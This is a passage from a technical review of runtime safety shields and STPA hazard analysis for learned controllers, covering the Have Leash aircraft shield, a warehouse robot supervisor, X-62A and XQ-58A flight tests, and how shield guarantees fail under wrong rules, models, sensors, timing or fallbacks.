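The monitor keeps the experiment within a smaller range of speeds and angles than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The shield has to work within the monitor's limits, because otherwise it might avoid the lead aircraft with a turn so tight that the monitor switches it off halfway through. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how large a margin the shield needs.

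The layers are also not fully independent. The shield and the monitor use the same position reports from the aircraft, so a single sensor error can cause errors in both. If each layer misses one dangerous event in a hundred, all three can therefore miss more than the one in a million expected if their misses were unrelated. The pilot can look out of the window, which is a separate source of information in the analysis.

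The pilot's request to take control goes through the envelope monitor, so the appendix lists the monitor's failure to switch control when the pilot asks as an unsafe control action. The proposed remedy is for the monitor to default to pilot control whenever it has a fault, and to notify the pilot. This helps only with faults that the monitor can detect.

### Requirements on the shield's output

The analysis of the signal from the shield to the control selector produced four groups of requirements:

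1. The shield must correct any command that would violate safe separation or take the aircraft out of the approved airspace.
2. The shield's own manoeuvres must respect the aircraft's structure, its flight envelope and the pilot's physical limits.
3. The shield must act only when necessary.
4. If the shield fails or cannot find a safe command, the crew must follow a contingency plan. For a failed correction, the shield must alert the pilot and send an error signal that makes the selector switch to pilot control.

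The second group deals with protective actions that cause a new hazard, as with the cart's loose load.

The first and third groups conflict in practice. A shield that steps in early misses few dangerous commands but interrupts many harmless ones. Hobbs and colleagues say designers should set acceptable rates for both errors, along with how often the shield must run and how much noise and delay it must tolerate. Without those numbers, nobody can test whether the shield acts "only when necessary".

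The fourth group is necessary because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. When the shield has no safe command, someone fit to fly has to take control. One entry in the appendix covers a pilot who is under physical stress from the agent's manoeuvres even though the aircraft has stayed within its limits. The remedy is for pilots to assess their own health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect a problem. That seems weak, since a pilot who is close to passing out may be unable to judge their own condition.

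### Soft constraints

The analysis produced some rules that are desirable but that the shield does not enforce. Hobbs and colleagues call these soft safety constraints. In the table, distance from the lead means horizontal distance.

| Soft constraint | When it applies | What the wingman should do |
|---|---|---|
| SSC1: Tail-nose separation | Within 500 feet of the lead | Keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail |
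| SSC2: Altitude | Within 500 feet of the lead | Stay at or below the lead's altitude |
| SSC3: Smooth flight | 100 to 300 feet from the lead | Close in at less than 10 feet per second, without abrupt manoeuvres |
| SSC4: Jet wash | Throughout | Stay 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds |

These constraints are soft because the risk grows the longer a violation lasts. An aircraft that crosses the lead's jet wash quickly may come to no harm, but one that stays in it suffers wear and may lose control. Developers use the soft constraints as penalties in training, and the safety pilot decides during the flight whether a violation is serious enough to justify intervening.

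For SSC1, the separation is

$$\text{TNS} = d \cos|\theta| - L_L - L_F,$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reference points and $\theta$ is the angle of the wingman off the lead's tail. $L_L$ is the length from the lead's reference point to its tail, and $L_F$ is the length from the wingman's nose to its reference point. Suppose both lengths are 25 feet and $d$ is 120 feet. At an angle of 30 degrees the separation is about 54 feet, which is acceptable. At 60 degrees it is only 10 feet, although the aircraft are no closer together.

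The printed formula for SSC3 gives the relative speed of the two aircraft but leaves out the limit of 10 feet per second, so a training program could not use it as it stands.

At least one of these rules, the one about jet wash, seems to be more than a preference, because staying in the jet wash too long can cause a loss of control (H2). The shield contains no model of jet wash, so a correction that avoids the lead could steer the wingman into the turbulent air behind it. The appendix leaves this risk to the safety pilot. A limit on the number of seconds the wingman may spend in the jet wash would match the risk better than a penalty, and a shield with a timer could enforce it.

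SSC1 and SSC2 also help the safety pilot, the last of the three layers, keep the lead in sight. The pilot therefore relies partly on rules that no machine enforces during the flight.

### What the analysis changed in the design

Hobbs and colleagues report that STPA showed the need for six more signals, numbered W12 to W17 in their diagram. They describe all six as feedback, though two of them carry settings from the crew to the machine:

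- The crew can switch the shield on or off and adjust it (W12).
- The agent reports its status, its faults and an explanation of its plan to the crew (W13).
- The control selector tells the crew whose commands it is using, and warns them if a signal is missing (W14).
- The crew can change the agent's settings (W15).
- The agent and the shield send their inputs and outputs to a data recorder (W16 and W17).

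The second change was a check of starting conditions. If the engineer activates the agent when the wingman is already flying fast towards the geofence, there may be no command that keeps it inside. The analysis showed the need to check the wingman's distance to both the geofence and the lead before each test. After some debate, the team put this check in the crew's interface, which warns them before the settings reach the shield.

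A related appendix entry covers a crew that turns the shield off and then on again in mid-flight, when the wingman has already broken a rule. The interface has to warn them first. The team also wrote down a previously unstated assumption that the geofence changes only while the safety pilot is flying.

Other unsafe control actions in the appendix have ordinary causes:

- **Wrong units:** The shield sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots. A command of 500 would then make the aircraft fly almost 70% too fast.
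- **Late command:** The shield's calculation takes longer than one control cycle. The remedy is to require an answer within part of the cycle.
- **Missing command:** The agent stops sending commands. The shield then uses the last one it received as the starting point for its own calculation.
- **Mixed timing:** The lead's report combines a new position with an old velocity, so the wingman has a false picture of where the lead is going. The remedy is to sample all the values at the same moment.
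- **Early takeover:** The pilot takes control while the agent is flying safely, and the test is lost. The remedy is to brief pilots on the limits of the shield and the monitor.

A proof about the shield's algorithm would not reveal any of these problems, so they are probably the best argument for doing the analysis.

The appendix is a work in progress. Many entries end with an instruction for the crew to follow a contingency plan, and the team acknowledges that writing those plans is a substantial task. Several requirements also seem to be copies that nobody finished editing. For example, if the lead's fuel reading is faulty, the requirement is to report an invalid orientation rate, so a literal implementation would warn the wingman about the wrong sensor.

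### A supervisor for warehouse robots

In March 2026, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presented a proposal from Amazon Robotics for a machine much more like the cart. The robot carries goods around a warehouse at up to 2 m/s, among people, at all hours. A neural network combines data from its laser scanner and depth camera into a picture of the surroundings. The network is the only learned part that the analysis covers. Conventional software plans the route and controls the motors, so the design has no reinforcement learning agent.

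The analysis lists three losses: injury or death, damage to the warehouse, and downtime. The three hazards are contact or near contact with a person, travelling fast near a person, and being in a restricted zone or unable to move. Two of the resulting constraints resemble the cart's rules. The robot must always stay further from a person than its braking distance, and it must slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

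Nine unsafe control actions follow:

| Command or signal | How it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| Stop | Missing with a person inside the braking distance; too late; or held when nobody is there |
| Resume moving | Given while a person is still 0.8 m away |
| Reduce speed | Missing, or too small a reduction, with a person within 2 m |
| Reroute | Missing when the path leads into a restricted zone |
| Update from the neural network | Based on a wrong position, or confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scene |

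Strictly, an update from a perception system is feedback rather than a control action, and Leveson and Thomas would treat a wrong update as part of a loss scenario. Hobbs and colleagues also analyse feedback as if it were a control action. Doing so is harmless and draws attention to the learned part of the system.

The scenarios show how a robot with no broken parts could still hit somebody. A second robot passes in front of the scanner and hides a person for 67 milliseconds. Workers wear yellow vests that the training images did not include. The lighting changes gradually, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. A fleet grows from 20 robots to 50, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, long enough for a robot at full speed to travel 36 cm.

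Negri derives eight requirements, each with a target:

| Requirement | Target |
|---|---|
| Send a stop command after detecting a person within braking distance | Within 100 ms in 95% of cases, and never more than 150 ms |
| Detect hazards | At least 98% over 50,000 scenarios |
| Order a speed of 0.5 m/s or less when perception becomes unreliable | Within 2 seconds |
| Keep detecting people after one type of sensor fails | At least 99% |
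| Intervene effectively | At least 95% success, with new hazards in under 2% of cases |
| Deliver safety commands | All within 50 ms, with up to three repeats |
| Know the robot's own position | Error below 0.2 m in 99% of cases |
| Show safety indicators to the operator | Investigate a fall of over 5% within 24 hours |

To meet them, the design adds a runtime supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. One part monitors the sensors, the delays and signs that the network is receiving unfamiliar input. Another predicts where the current movement will lead. A third chooses a response, which can be a change of mode, a lower speed or an emergency stop. The original robot could only carry on or make an emergency stop. The intermediate responses matter because unnecessary stops cause downtime, one of the three losses.

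This supervisor protects against perception errors, which the design of the Have Leash shield largely assumes won't occur. The supervisor can do this only if it detects that perception is unreliable. In the yellow vest scenario, the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so the monitor has to detect the problem from other evidence. Negri gives no figures for how often it would succeed.

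Some of the targets should also be reconsidered. The 100-millisecond limit starts when the robot detects a person, so a robot that never detects the person meets this requirement. A detection rate of 98% allows hazards to go unnoticed in 1,000 of the 50,000 scenarios. The speed limit near people begins at a distance of 2 m, but a robot moving at 2 m/s can travel 4 m in the two seconds allowed before the order to slow down.

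The records that link hazards to unsafe control actions are also inconsistent. One table links both unsafe updates from the neural network to the hazard of touching a person, but the summary table lists them only under restricted zones and blocked robots. An engineer who used the summary to check for collision risks would miss them.

Negri states that the new design satisfies all eight requirements, but this is the design's goal. In March 2026, the analysis, architecture and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had yet to schedule either a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120.

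### What followed Have Leash

The Have Leash analysis led to an argument for certification. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how an aircraft with a neural network and a shield could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the sections they studied, they found two criteria that a complex network could not easily satisfy. One requires evaluating how the software could contribute to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function.

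They argue that every command from the network passes through the shield, which lets only safe commands out, so reviewers can examine the shield instead of the network. For the first criterion, this works only for hazards that the shield's rules prevent. In Have Leash, those hazards are leaving the airspace and colliding with the lead, so the others need separate evidence.

Rowanhill and colleagues list 51 pieces of evidence that a future applicant would have to collect, including mathematical proofs, simulation results and a set of STPA tables. To show that a safety constraint is correct, the applicant provides a written specification, a peer review and an official's signature, so people still have to judge what the minimum distance should be. The paper contains no flight data.

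A shield of a similar kind has since flown on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 with 14 test points. Their shield mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the safety margin that would remain if the backup turn started now, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, but $\lambda$ rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over completely.

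The shield kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside the geofence, even when the pilot tried to break several limits at once. The g-load exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The shield had limited the commanded load, but the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the team's simple model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot and the shield pushed in opposite directions. The team could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control.

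These flights are good evidence that such a shield can enforce a geofence on a real jet. They did not test Have Leash, because a person was flying and the team left collision avoidance with other aircraft for later. A hostile pilot is a demanding test of the shield, but a neural network may change its commands faster than a pilot can move the stick.

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes 2023 tests in an air combat programme. In autumn 2025, the Have Remy project used about six flights to test agents that dodge simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the two-person crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The article does not mention STPA or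 a shield that corrects individual commands.

### Whether anybody has run the whole chain

No published study appears to derive rules with STPA, build them into a shield, apply the shield to a trained reinforcement learning agent and measure the result. Several studies cover some of these steps.

| Study | STPA | Runtime protection | Learned agent | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Yes | Designed | Planned | None |
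| Negri | Yes | Designed | None; perception only | Targets |
| Senczyszyn | Yes | None; hazards lead to retraining | Yes | Success rates in simulation |
| Gautham and colleagues | Yes | Detects hazards only | None | Detection times in simulation |
| Bombarda and colleagues | None reported | Yes | Yes | Crashes in simulation |
| Singletary and colleagues | None reported | Yes | None; human pilot | Flight data |

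The closest real case is the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* reports that AI agents flew it from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on 25 July. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the safety work for this first flight in 2023. Developers had trained the agents in simulation with deep reinforcement learning. Before the flight, the test team applied STPA in three sessions that took 11 days, including training. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the existing safeguards would be enough.

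The aircraft had command limiters, which cut each of the agent's commands down to a permitted range. If the speed or altitude went out of bounds, another mechanism disabled the agent, and the remote pilot could also disable it at any time. The analysis found three weaknesses:

- **The limiters checked each command separately.** They could not block an unsafe combination of commands that were each acceptable alone. They also had no memory, so an agent could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without exceeding a limit.
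- **The team could not easily change the bounds that disabled the agent.** They therefore couldn't test this mechanism without flying the aircraft to its real limits.
- **The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the agent was doing.** The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode.

Have Leash had already addressed the third problem on paper, with the signals that tell the crew the agent's status and whose commands the aircraft is following.

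Bowers and Thomas conclude that the safeguards were effective but imperfect, and that the aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent every likely problem. The design was already fixed by the time of the analysis, so the team had to make up for some of the gaps with extra test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing STPA during design instead. They do not report how often the limiters or other safeguards intervened during the flight, so even in this case we cannot tell how much the protection contributed.

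## How a shield can fail, and what its guarantee covers

A shield's guarantee is a conditional statement. The cart never comes within 1 m of a standing person if it starts in the safe set and five premises hold:

1. **Rule:** The rule forbids every hazardous state.
2. **Model:** The model includes everything that the cart and its surroundings can do.
3. **Sensors:** The readings are accurate within stated limits.
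4. **Timing:** The shield finishes each check before the motor needs the command.
5. **Fallback:** The cart carries out the fallback action as the model predicts.

A mathematical proof about the shield assumes the last four premises and, as with the water tank's valve, does not address the first. In *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate model of the world the central assumption of the approach.

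If each of the five premises fails on one delivery in 1,000, the failures can add up to five deliveries in 1,000 that the guarantee doesn't cover. Most of these will probably end without harm, but only because nobody happened to be in the way.

### How each premise can fail

A shield can fail because its rule is wrong. Suppose a long parcel sticks out 0.6 m in front of the cart, and the sensor measures the gap from the chassis. At a measured gap of 1 m, the parcel is 0.4 m from the person, even though the shield has enforced its rule perfectly. Somebody has to notice the problem and redefine the gap to start at the front of the load, because more computation would not help.

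**Model.** In the model of the cart, each brake command lowers the speed by 1 m/s. With a very heavy load, the reduction might be only 0.5 m/s. From 2 m/s, the cart then covers 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 m before it stops, instead of 1 m. The shield still lets the cart travel at 2 m/s when the person is 2 m away, so the cart hits the person. Engineers can model the heaviest permitted load and add a scale that keeps an overloaded cart from starting.

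A range sensor can overestimate a gap, and the shield then permits speeds that are too fast for the agent to stop in time. The usual remedy is a safety margin.

A shield can fail by acting too late. When the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is 2 m from a person, the shield has to send a brake command. If the command arrives a second late and the motor keeps its speed in the meantime, the cart reaches the person. Looking up answers in a stored table makes delays less likely, but the computer can still crash. A timer in the motor controller can apply the brakes if no new command arrives in time. The required gaps then have to include the distance the cart travels before the timer runs out.

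**Fallback.** A brake command does nothing if the brake has failed. The wheel sensor can reveal the failure by showing that the speed has not dropped, and an independent backup brake can then take over. But detecting the failure takes one second, during which a cart moving at 2 m/s covers 2 m, so the backup brake prevents the collision only if the required gaps include that distance. Testing the brakes before each shift is cheaper and catches faults that are already present.

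### The shield as a controller

A shield sends commands to the motor, so an STPA analyst can treat it as a controller and ask when its own actions are unsafe. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to the cart's shield. H-1 is a gap of less than 1 m, and H-2 is the load leaving the cart.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided: fails to correct | The shield does not replace an accelerate command when the speed is 1 m/s and the gap is 3 m. [H-1] | The range sensor reads 4 m. |
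| Provided: corrects needlessly | The shield brakes at 2 m/s when the load is loose and the nearest person is 10 m away. [H-2] | A glass door reflects the sensor's beam. |
| Too late | The shield starts to brake from 2 m/s after the gap has fallen below 2 m. [H-1] | Another program is using the processor. |
| Stopped too soon: hands back control | The shield returns control to the agent when the speed is 1 m/s and the gap is less than 2 m. [H-1] | The person bends down below the beam, and the reading jumps to 9 m. |

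Inverting the last entry gives the constraint that once the shield has begun an emergency stop, it must keep control until the cart stands still, even if the obstacle disappears from the readings. The drawback is that every false reading that triggers a stop then causes a complete one. Staff who often see the cart stop for no reason may start switching the shield off, which would be worse than either error.

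A shield's correction can also be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues list the case in which the shield sends a command that breaks the separation rule or makes the aircraft lose control. They suggest this happens because the aircraft is outside its expected operating conditions. The shield has then calculated a command that would be safe under the expected conditions but is unsafe under the actual ones.

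### Readings that are too long

In the table's first entry, the true gap is 3 m, the sensor reads 4 m and the speed is 1 m/s. Accelerating to 2 m/s needs a gap of 4 m, so the shield permits it. The cart then reaches the person even if the next reading is correct and the shield brakes at once.

If readings may be up to 1 m too long, the shield has to subtract 1 m from each of them. That is the same as adding 1 m to every required gap:

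| New speed | Gap needed with perfect readings | Reading needed if it may be 1 m too long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 1 m/s | 2 m | 3 m |
| 2 m/s | 4 m | 5 m |

A reading of 4 m no longer permits the acceleration. The margin restricts the cart even when the sensor is working perfectly. Suppose the cart approaches a standing person from 10 m away at 2 m/s. Without the margin, it is 2 m away after four seconds and can stop at 1 m. With the margin, it has to slow down at 4 m, takes five seconds to reach 2 m, and must stop there. It therefore can no longer deliver to a hatch where somebody always stands 1.5 m away. The margin also halves the cart's top speed whenever the nearest person is between 4 and 5 m ahead.

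The margin can also leave the shield without a permitted command. Suppose the sensor reads 5 m, the true gap is 4 m, and the cart holds 2 m/s. The true gap is then 2 m, and the sensor reads it correctly. The cart can slow only to 1 m/s, which requires a reading of at least 3 m, so the shield permits no command. Braking is still safe, because the earlier reading meant that the gap was at least 4 m and the cart has covered only 2 m since. A shield that stores earlier readings can calculate this, but one that uses only the latest reading has to rely on its fallback action.

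### Errors without a useful limit

Some sensor errors are too large for a margin to cover. A camera may completely miss a person in dark clothing, and a margin that allowed for this would keep the cart from ever moving. Engineers can instead limit how often such errors occur.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of possible values. Engineers compare the sensor's estimates with known true values and use the errors to build sets that contain the true value with a chosen probability. The shield then permits a command only if it is safe for every value in the set. If a reading of 4 m stands for a gap of 3, 4 or 5 m, the shield blocks the acceleration because it would be unsafe at 3 m. In a case study of a system that steers aircraft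 along taxiways by camera, this shield reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that treated the camera's estimates as correct.

The chosen probability applies to each reading, so a 95% guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. If the sets contain the truth 95% of the time, a sensor that reports once a second will give a wrong set about 180 times an hour, though most of these errors may be harmless.

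When a set is large, the shield may also find that no command is safe for every value in it. Scarbro and colleagues suggest then ending autonomous operation or handing control to a person. They also recommend estimating before deployment how often this will happen, so that designers can judge whether their sensor is good enough.

Conformal prediction also assumes that the readings in use resemble those in the calibration data. This assumption can fail even if the sensor and the building stay the same. Suppose engineers calibrate the camera while a careful human drives the cart, and the agent then drives much closer to people. If the camera is less accurate at short range, errors will be more common than the calibration suggested.

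*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this by estimating the error rate separately for each true state. The agent's driving style changes how often the cart is 3 m from somebody, but not how often the camera is wrong at 3 m. The paper uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only imperfect signs of the true state, and gives each error rate as a range because the data are limited. For example, 100 correct readings in a row at 3 m are still compatible with an error rate of almost 3%.

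At each step, the shield uses the past commands and readings to calculate which probabilities the true states could have. It permits a command only if, even in the worst case, the chance that the command is safe meets a chosen minimum. Suppose that after a reading of 4 m, the best estimate is a 4% chance that the true gap is 3 m, where accelerating is unsafe, but the data are consistent with anything from 2% to 8%. Accelerating then has a 96% chance of being safe by the best estimate and 92% in the worst case. If the minimum is 95%, this shield blocks the command, while a shield that used only the best estimate would permit it.

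The ranges cover uncertainty from limited data, but they may not cover changes in the error rates themselves, such as those caused by a dirty lens or a new type of lighting. Computing the worst case also takes a lot of computation. Across four simulated tasks, Scarbro and Mangal found that the version with a full guarantee was practical for small models but not for the largest. A version that samples possible cases needs less computation and can handle larger models, but it lacks the same guarantee.

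### Learning how the machine moves

The overloaded cart hit the person because its model had the wrong value for the brakes. Engineers could use the worst value imaginable, but the cart would then move very slowly even with an empty tray. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with such a cautious bound and improves it by measurement. Engineers prove safety once, for every value the bound could take.

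If the cart brakes steadily at a rate of at least $b$, it needs at most $v^2/2b$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Ignoring reaction time, the shield therefore requires

$$g \ge 1 + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the engineers know only that $b$ is at least 0.5 m/s², travelling at 2 m/s needs a gap of 5 m. Once measurements show that $b$ is at least 0.8 m/s², 3.5 m is enough.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The engineers set a limit, which Feng and colleagues call a safety budget, on the total chance of error. Each update uses part of this budget, and once none is left, the bounds stay as they are. The program that decides which measurements to combine cannot access their values or reuse a measurement in a later cycle, which prevents it from keeping only the measurements that make the brakes look good.

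The tests covered two train tasks, a robot that must find a bridge in the dark, and an aircraft that must avoid another aircraft. The table compares agents with no shield, with a shield that keeps its cautious starting values, and with the adaptive shield. For the train on varied tracks, it shows results for the setting with irregular slopes and low sensor noise.

| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
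|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, and the adaptive one recovered most of the reward that the fixed one lost. Shielding increased the computation needed for training by at most 15%. For most of the tasks, the safety budget was one in ten million per episode. The experiments were too small to confirm a figure that low, so the guarantee depends on the proof and its premises.

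The method no longer needs exact numbers in the model, but it does need the equations to have the right form, the measurement noise to follow the stated distribution, and unknown parameters such as the braking rate to stay constant. Brakes wear out, and a bound of this kind can only tighten, so it can't adjust to the wear. Suppose the learned lower bound on $b$ is 0.9 m/s² in June, and the true value falls to 0.7 m/s² by December. The shield still permits 2 m/s at a gap of 3.2 m, and the cart stops less than 0.4 m from the person.

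Feng and colleagues let a bound loosen for quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a railway track. The shield becomes more cautious as the train moves further from its last measurement. A bound on the brakes could loosen with time in the same way, if we knew how fast brakes can wear. A simpler solution is to discard the estimate and start again at the beginning of each shift.

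Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, build a shield that does not use equations of motion. They learn the machine's behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with its uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the machine carried it out and a simple backup controller then took over. The predicted range of states must stay safe throughout and end inside a region where the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the prediction fails either test, the backup controller takes over at once.

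The shield calculates these ranges with a formula, which matters when the tolerated risk is small. Checking a risk of one in 100,000 by simulation, with 99% confidence, would take about 460,000 simulated runs for every action. (Goodall and Belardinelli print 46,000, which is the figure for a risk of one in 10,000.)

By the end of training, the measured probability of staying safe was 100% on all ten simulated tasks. On seven of them, the reward was also the highest or tied for highest among the fully safe methods. But some violations occurred early in training, when the learned model was still inaccurate. A real machine would therefore need data from a safer source before its agent began to explore.

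The new premises are a well-calibrated statistical model, a working backup controller and a correct safe region for that controller. They are hard to meet for complicated machines. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot never fell and earned the full reward for staying upright, but the agent never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli also derived this robot's backup controller from the simulator's physics, so designing the backup still required a model of the machine.

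### Changing the rules during operation

Other methods keep the machine's equations the same and change the rules or the assumptions about its surroundings. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar room can't have a complete list of forbidden places because it hasn't seen the furniture yet. Computing a new shield whenever it sees a new obstacle may take too long.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute the parts of the shield in advance. They divide the area the robot can see into cells, 400 in the coarsest version, and compute one small shield for an obstacle in each cell. Computing a shield for every combination of obstacles would take 2^400 calculations. During operation, the software takes the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the commands that all of them permit. It then removes any command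 that leads to a dead end, since two obstacles can form a trap that neither would form alone.

Switching shields while the robot is moving creates another risk, because the new shield may have no safe command for the robot's current position. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the sensor's range as forbidden, so the current shield can always keep the robot inside the area it has already seen. If the next shield has no safe command, the robot keeps using the current shield until a later one has a safe command.

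Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on cell size. In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the robot's model uses time steps of 0.1 seconds, so although a simulation can pause for an update, a real robot would have to slow down or keep using its old shield.

This method does not require knowing the exact rule in advance, but it makes the timing premise harder to meet. It also assumes that every obstacle stands still, so it would not protect people walking in a corridor. The robot also sometimes got stuck, a problem Corsi and colleagues leave for later work.

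A shield can fail when an assumption about its surroundings is false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it could set off an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

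A checker compares each observed step with the assumptions. When it finds a violation, the software pauses the agent and repairs the shield:

1. It weakens the assumption until it allows what has just happened.
2. It tests whether a shield can still enforce all the rules.
3. If not, it weakens a rule as little as possible.
4. It builds a new shield from the result.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulation where high water and methane never occurred together, then tested them in one where they did. With a fixed shield that enforced both rules wherever possible, no test episode complied fully with the repaired rules. With the adaptive shield, every episode complied fully, and the average reward was only slightly lower, at −765 compared with −747.

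In a modified version of the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the shield assumed. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the fixed shield and in none with the adaptive shield. However, the agent had not learned to play under the new conditions, and its average reward with the adaptive shield fell from 225 in training to 59.

The pump's perfect score measures compliance with the weakened rules, so an episode in which the mine floods while methane is present would count as a success. Putting methane safety ahead of flood prevention may well be right, but it is a decision about which loss to accept. Georgescu and colleagues describe the repair as needing no human intervention, yet they made this decision themselves by assuming that running the pump while methane is present is more dangerous than flooding. For a real mine, the stakeholders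 should rank the losses before the software trades one off against another.

The method relies on the first violation of an assumption being visible and leaving time for a repair, rather than on the assumptions being true. The submarine had that time because three quarters of its oxygen remained when the faster loss began. The cart would have no such reserve. If its shield assumes that people stand still, it can already be too late to stop when a reading first shows somebody walking towards the cart.

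### Reopening the hazard analysis

Adaptive shields can correct some mistakes without human help, but each correction is evidence about the hazard analysis. Georgescu and colleagues' software keeps a human-readable record of every assumption and rule it changes. Engineers should review these changes and decide whether each weakened rule still protects against the original loss.

The cart can collect similar evidence with a simple comparison. Each second, the shield predicts the next gap, and one second later the sensor measures it. After the cart holds 2 m/s from a gap of 4 m, the reading should be 2 m. If it is 1 m, the person has moved, the cart has gone faster than the model allows, or one of the readings was wrong. Each explanation sends the analysts back to a different part of their work:

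| Evidence from operation | Part of the analysis to reopen |
|---|---|
| Somebody is hurt or frightened although the cart broke no rule | The losses and hazards |
| People move in a way that the model excludes | The variables in the process model and the safe set |
| A reading is wrong by more than the margin allows | The loss scenarios for sensors, and every required gap |
| The shield misses a deadline | The shield's own unsafe control actions |
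| The cart slows less than the model predicts after a brake command | The loss scenarios for the brakes, and every required gap |
| The shield begins to intervene much more often in one place | The agent's training, or a change in the building |

Operators should decide in advance which events stop the cart at once and which can wait for a review. A single braking failure should probably take the cart out of service, while a slow rise in interventions can wait until the end of the week. A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 3,000 deliveries without a hazard, the true rate could still be about one hazard in 1,000 deliveries.

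Some failures produce no evidence that an adaptive shield could use. When a frail person jumps out of a cart's way and falls, every reading and prediction can be correct, so the software has no failed assumption in its model to repair. The same is true of any danger that depends on something the cart can't measure, such as whether a person has noticed the cart.

To guarantee that high water always goes down eventually, the pump's designers have to assume that the methane will eventually clear for long enough. This assumption is a liveness property with no deadline, so no finite record can prove it false. Georgescu and colleagues suggest a warning after a long wait, which leaves the decision to an engineer.

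A constant sensor error can also stay hidden. Suppose every reading is 1 m too long. As the cart approaches at 2 m/s, the sensor reports 7, 5 and 3 m while the true gaps are 6, 4 and 2 m. Each reading is 2 m below the last, as the model predicts, so the comparison does not reveal the error. More data of the same kind would only make the shield's estimates look more reliable. A second sensor of a different type or a check with a tape measure could expose the error.
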